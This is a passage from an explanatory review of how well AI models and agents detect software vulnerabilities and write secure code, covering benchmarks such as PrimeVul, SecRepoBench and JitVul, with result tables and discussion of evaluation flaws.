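Newer models can still score poorly. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven models on 200 of these pairs, and the share each model got right ranged from 7% to 18%. Grok 4.3 scored highest, at 18%, and GPT-5.2 scored 8%. Net scores across the seven models ranged from −3 to 14 points.

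Looking up information about known flaws sometimes helps. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems that search a collection of past flaws or labeled examples and add what they find to the prompt, using up to 22 open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. The best combination got 22% of the pairs right. One system, VulTriage, originally had a reported score of 33.8% with GPT-4o, but it reached at most 21% with the open models, and only five of those models reliably produced answers in a readable format. With one retrieval system, Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 of 0.67 but got none of the pairs right, because it flagged nearly everything.

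The highest published figure is 64.4%, from a system called Phoenix, but it isn't a fair comparison. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Security Is Relative*, describe how Phoenix first writes a security rule for each pair and then judges both functions against it. It writes the rule from the vulnerable function, the repaired function, the CVE description and the developer's message about the fix. These inputs reveal the answer, and a developer looking for an unknown flaw would have only the code.

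The best result without such a leak appears to be the 42% reported in *SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026), published in November. The system can search the rest of the project as well as read the function. One AI agent lists suspicious statements, and a second looks for evidence to confirm or reject each one. The system calls a function vulnerable if the second agent confirms at least one. The table shows the outcomes for 200 PrimeVul pairs, in percent.

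| Model | Both right | Both called vulnerable | Both called harmless | Reversed | Right minus reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0 | 51.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 39.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 29.5 | 54.0 | 10.0 | 6.5 | 23.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 32.5 | 37.0 | 4.5 | 21.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 23.5 | 18.0 | 53.5 | 5.0 | 18.5 |

Opus 5.5's net score is more than eight times GPT-4's from 2024. Qwen 3.8 still gets fewer pairs right than random guessing would, although it clearly distinguishes flaws from repairs. With only 200 pairs, the margin of error on the 42% is about seven points either way. Most of the flaws became public in 2021 or 2022, so they may have been in the models' training data, though a model that had memorized the fixes should have flagged less of the repaired code.

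Access to the project may not be the main reason for the improvement. In *MetaVul*, Ceka, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave models a single function and no tools, but had an AI agent repeatedly rewrite the instructions and the program around the model, using a separate set of pairs. The largest gain on 430 PrimeVul pairs was 25.8 points, with DeepSeek V4 Flash. They call this a 2.9-fold improvement, which implies a rise from about 14% to 39%. One of the group, Baishakhi Ray, also co-wrote the PrimeVul paper.

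It is harder to say what 42% means for a developer. Opus 5.5 flagged 94% of the vulnerable functions and 54% of the repaired ones. Pinzger and colleagues calculate that if 3% of a project's functions were vulnerable, developers would have to inspect about 20 flagged functions to find one that was vulnerable. This assumes the system flags ordinary harmless functions as often as repaired ones. StarCoder2 flagged repaired functions about 15 times as often as harmless functions in general, so the estimate could be far too pessimistic. The group plans to test ordinary functions next. Until then, nobody can calculate a false positive rate for this system to compare with the 0.5% limit in VD-S.

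Some of the false alarms may also point to real flaws other than the repaired one. Pinzger and colleagues rescored the pairs so that an alarm on a repaired function counted as an error only if it described the flaw that the developers had fixed. Although the new rule also required the system to explain the flaw in the vulnerable function correctly, not just flag the function, Opus 5.5's score rose from 42% to 75.5%. Nobody has checked how many of the alarms that no longer counted as errors were right. Wang and Huang examined 97 of Phoenix's false alarms and judged that 17 pointed to genuine security concerns.

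A detector with a low pair score may still find vulnerabilities in practice. Ceka and colleagues cite an April 2026 test in which a security company found that Claude Opus 4.6 struggled to tell PrimeVul's vulnerable functions from their repaired versions. Anthropic had already shown the same model finding previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software.

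## What would a realistic test on whole software projects look like?

One possible reason for that mismatch is that PrimeVul shows the model a single function, while an agent looking for flaws can read the whole project. Ding and colleagues themselves wrote in 2024 that having a model decide from one function whether code is vulnerable "may be asking an impossible question," because the answer usually depends on code elsewhere, for example on whether a caller has already checked the input. They expected even a human to struggle with this, and recommended giving models more of the surrounding code.

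One function in DiverseVul, from Google's TensorFlow Lite, divides the size of some data by the number of pieces to split it into. The program crashes if a caller asks for zero pieces, but the function is harmless if every caller rules out zero first, so nobody can tell whether it is vulnerable without seeing the callers.

Risse and colleagues, who give this example, measured how common the problem is. They took 100 functions labeled "vulnerable" from each of the datasets BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours on them and concluded that 151 of the 300 really were vulnerable. None of the 151 could be identified as vulnerable from its own code alone. In most cases the reader also had to know what another function does or what values the callers pass in. The researchers then took 90 functions labeled "harmless" and, for 82 of them, managed to invent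 a program in which the function would be dangerous.

If the functions don't contain the answer, something else must explain the high scores. The same team trained a simple classifier using only how often each word appeared in a function. It reached an F1 of 86% on BigVul, where the best published detector had 96%, and 62% on Devign, where the best had 68%. On DiverseVul it reached 11%, compared with 48% for the best detector, so word counts can't explain the scores there.

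The team didn't examine PrimeVul, but PrimeVul draws on BigVul and DiverseVul, and cleaner labels don't solve this problem. The ONEFUNC rule confirms that developers repaired only one function, but a reader may still be unable to recognize the flaw in it. PrimeVul's low scores are therefore weaker evidence against the models than Ding and colleagues' conclusions suggest, because even a good model would fail if the test were impossible.

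Missing context doesn't explain every failure, though. A function that divides by an unchecked number is more suspicious than one that checks it first, so a model could beat chance without being certain. The *MetaVul* system greatly improved a model's pair score without giving it any extra code, so something besides missing context had been lowering its score.

### SecRepoBench

*SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete whole-project benchmark from Chen's group. It tests whether AI can write secure code rather than detect flaws, so its scores neither confirm nor refute the PrimeVul results. Its design is still relevant because the researchers grade answers by running the program instead of relying on a label.

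The researchers started from a collection of more than 5,000 flaws in C and C++ programs, all found by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs unusual inputs until they crash. They turned 318 of these flaws, from 27 projects, into tasks.

1. They chose flaws whose repair changed only one function, and cut the repaired part out of it. If that part was nothing but a security check, they removed some neighboring code too, so that the gap would not give the answer away.
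2. GPT-4o drafted a description of what the missing code should do, and the researchers edited out any hints about security.
3. They renamed one variable to discourage models from reciting code seen in pre-training. Some models had repeated the developers' code word for word before this change, but the group saw no such cases afterwards.
4. The model fills the gap. Working alone, it also receives five related functions. As an agent, it can explore the whole project.
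5. The researchers compile the project and run two kinds of test. The code is correct if it passes the developers' own unit tests, at least one of which must use the function. It is secure if the input that crashed the vulnerable version no longer causes a crash.

The main score is secure-pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is both correct and secure. Fu, Chen and two co-authors introduced it in 2024. If a model writes *n* programs for a task and *s* of them pass both kinds of test, the score for that task is:

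secure-pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, so the fraction is the chance that all *k* programs fail. A model with three good programs out of ten scores 30% for *k* = 1 and 53% for *k* = 2. SecRepoBench uses *k* = 1 and averages over all tasks.

Earlier studies used a "security rate," the share of secure programs among the distinct programs that compile. This measure ignores whether the code works, so a model can improve its rate by writing useless code that contains nothing to attack. In a May lecture, *Insecurity of AI Coding Assistants*, Chen (2026) gave the example of prefix tuning, a defense that steers a model toward secure code. Its inventors had reported that it raised the security rate from 59% to 92%. Chen's slides show a gain of 18.26% on the old measure, but only 2.07% when the code also has to work.

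Shen and colleagues tested 29 models on their own and 15 combinations of a model with an agent framework, which is software that lets the model explore files and use tools. GPT-5 scored highest of the models on their own, at 39.3%. It had scored 53.8% on BaxBench, an earlier benchmark in which models write small, self-contained server programs. The best agent, OpenAI's o3 in the OpenHands framework, scored 53.5%. The table gives results in percent. Its last column, calculated from two of the others, is the share of correct code that was also secure.

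| Setup | Correct | Secure | Both (secure-pass@1) | Secure, if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 54.1 | 61.3 | 39.3 | 73 |
| GPT-5 in OpenHands | 79.6 | 66.0 | 51.3 | 64 |
| o3 alone | 47.5 | 51.9 | 32.4 | 68 |
| o3 in OpenHands | 76.4 | 67.9 | 53.5 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 52.2 | 46.2 | 31.1 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 74.5 | 66.7 | 50.3 | 68 |

Agents wrote far more working code, but that code wasn't reliably safer. For GPT-5, the share of correct code that was also secure fell from 73% to 64%, perhaps because the agent completed harder tasks. With any of these three agents, a developer who accepted everything that passed the unit tests would reintroduce a known flaw about one time in three. The best agent's most common mistake in working code was leaving out a necessary check.

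Reminding the model about security didn't help much either. According to Chen's slides, it raised secure-pass@1 by only 1.6 points on SecRepoBench, compared with an average of 19 points on SecCodePLT, another benchmark.

The benchmark leaves out flaws whose fixes span several functions. Its security test checks code against only one input. A different input might trigger the same flaw, and the new code might contain other flaws, so the "secure" figures are best read as upper limits. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so the scores don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

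UMIACS's *Evaluating the Use of LLM Agents to Provide Better Software Security* (2024) describes a two-year project that Chen leads with $1.7 million from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The project aims to build agents that can find, analyze and repair flaws, and broader benchmarks that cover all three stages of a defender's work. The benchmarks will use difficult flaws that people have already solved but that the models haven't seen in training. Open Philanthropy also helped fund SecRepoBench, whose tests could be used to evaluate repairs, because a good repair must stop the crash and keep the program working. Those tests don't measure whether an agent would have found the flaw in the first place.

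### Detectors that can read the project

Other groups have tested detection with the project available. Yildiz, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories*, built the JitVul benchmark from 879 of the CVEs in PrimeVul. They used the dataset's commit records to recover the surrounding code, as Ding and colleagues had intended. For each flaw, they supply two versions of the project, one from when the function became vulnerable and one from after it was fixed. The projects contain nearly 3,000 code files on average.

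In JitVul, the detector judges only the function that a commit has just changed, much as an automatic check on new code would. Yildiz and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini either the function alone, the function with a few related ones, or tools for looking up its callers, the functions it calls and their definitions. Agents with these tools were better at telling vulnerable code from repaired code. But their reasoning was often inconsistent between the two versions, and they sometimes read too much into the security checks. Because half of the samples are vulnerable, JitVul can't measure how many false alarms an agent would raise in ordinary code.

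Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) came closer to real use in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* by having tools scan whole projects or large parts of them. In one experiment, the tools searched for 265 known flaws in C, C++ and Java code. In another, they searched for an unknown number of flaws in recent versions of 24 active projects or modules, including parts of the Linux kernel. Each search was for one category of weakness.

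The researchers tested two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, along with five specialized AI detectors and four conventional analyzers, which apply rules written by people. The table shows results for both agents, two specialized detectors (RepoAudit and IRIS, which each handle only some of the languages) and one conventional analyzer (CodeQL).

| Tool | Known flaws found | Warnings on active projects | Wrong, among warnings checked |
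|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 165 of 265 (62%) | 44 | 20% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 192 of 265 (72%) | 131 | 79% |
| CodeQL | 37 of 265 (14%) | 6,874 | 85% |
| RepoAudit (GPT-5.4) | 2 of 110 (2%) | 453 | 95% |
| IRIS (GPT-5.4) | 33 of 105 (31%) | 268 | 79% |

The general agents found far more of the known flaws than the tools built to detect vulnerabilities. A stronger model wasn't enough to close the gap, since RepoAudit ran on the same model as Codex. Li, Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the specialized tools' rigid procedures. RepoAudit, for example, starts from a fixed list of common functions that reserve or release memory, but many projects write their own.

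An agent with access to a whole project can still miss the relevant part of it. Both agents missed a memory leak in a file of more than 17,000 lines because they overlooked the project's own function for reserving memory. When the researchers supplied a list of such functions, the number of leaks found, out of 50, rose from 34 to 45 for Codex, from 40 to 48 for Claude Code, and from 3 to 28 for CodeQL. Missing context also caused false alarms. Claude Code reported one nonexistent leak because it hadn't noticed that the calling function cleans up after a failure, a mistake that a model shown only one function could also make.

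### Flaws that nobody had reported

Testing AI on known flaws can't show whether it finds new ones. In her May 2026 lecture, Chen linked to two reports of AI systems that had each found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. One system was Google's Big Sleep, and the other came from Team Atlanta, a competitor in the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for systems that find and repair flaws automatically. Chen used the reports to introduce automatic repair, not to reassess her earlier work on detection. But they are relevant to the 2024 conclusion of Ding and colleagues that code language models were still far from useful for finding flaws and that the field might need an entirely new approach.

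A confirmed discovery provides evidence that no benchmark does, because the system had to find the flaw in a complete project, with no researcher to choose the function and no published report to memorize. Developers can also confirm the flaw by making the program fail. Risse and colleagues suggested that evaluations have detectors produce a test case that demonstrates the flaw. Anyone could then run the test instead of arguing about whether a label is correct.

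The SQLite finds don't show what the systems missed, and they give no false alarm rate unless someone also counts the reports that turned out to be wrong. A benchmark is meant to measure both. Published finds are also a biased sample, because people write about searches that succeed. The same limits apply to the WordPress flaw that the journalist Otto found with free AI models.

Li, Jiang and colleagues' search of active projects gives a fuller account because it counts wrong warnings as well as correct ones. Codex raised 44 warnings, of which 35 were judged correct and nine wrong. Claude Code raised 131, of which 28 were judged correct. Codex used more steps per warning, while Claude Code often reported suspicious code before fully checking it.

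Codex also made the first judgment on every tool's warnings, including its own, which could have biased the results in its favor. The researchers then checked by hand up to five "correct" and five "wrong" verdicts for each tool on each project. Codex never had more than five of either on a project, so they presumably checked all 44 of its warnings. Across all the tools, they agreed with 94% of the verdicts they checked. This is good evidence, but weaker than a fix by the project's own developers.

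The 20% in the table is a false discovery rate, the share of warnings that are wrong, not the false positive rate that VD-S limits. The study doesn't count functions, so it gives no false positive rate and allows only a rough comparison. The projects contain about 25 million lines of code, so even if the average function were 100 lines long, the 0.5% limit would allow more than 1,200 false alarms. Codex raised nine. Each search covered only one category of weakness, so a full search would raise more false alarms. The agent may also have left much of the code unread.

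Codex cost about $5.40 per project and Claude Code about $9.70. Claude Code cost less than Codex per warning ($1.77 against $2.93) but more per warning judged correct (about $8.30 against $3.70). These figures cover only the AI services, not the time people spend checking the results. RepoAudit, running on an older model, cost more than $1,200 on a single project.

Nobody knows how many flaws Codex missed in the active projects. The nearest estimate comes from the other experiment, where it missed 38% of the known flaws. It could miss a larger share of new flaws, because the models may have read about the known ones in training. For 21 of the 24 active projects, by contrast, the version searched was newer than the models' reported training data.
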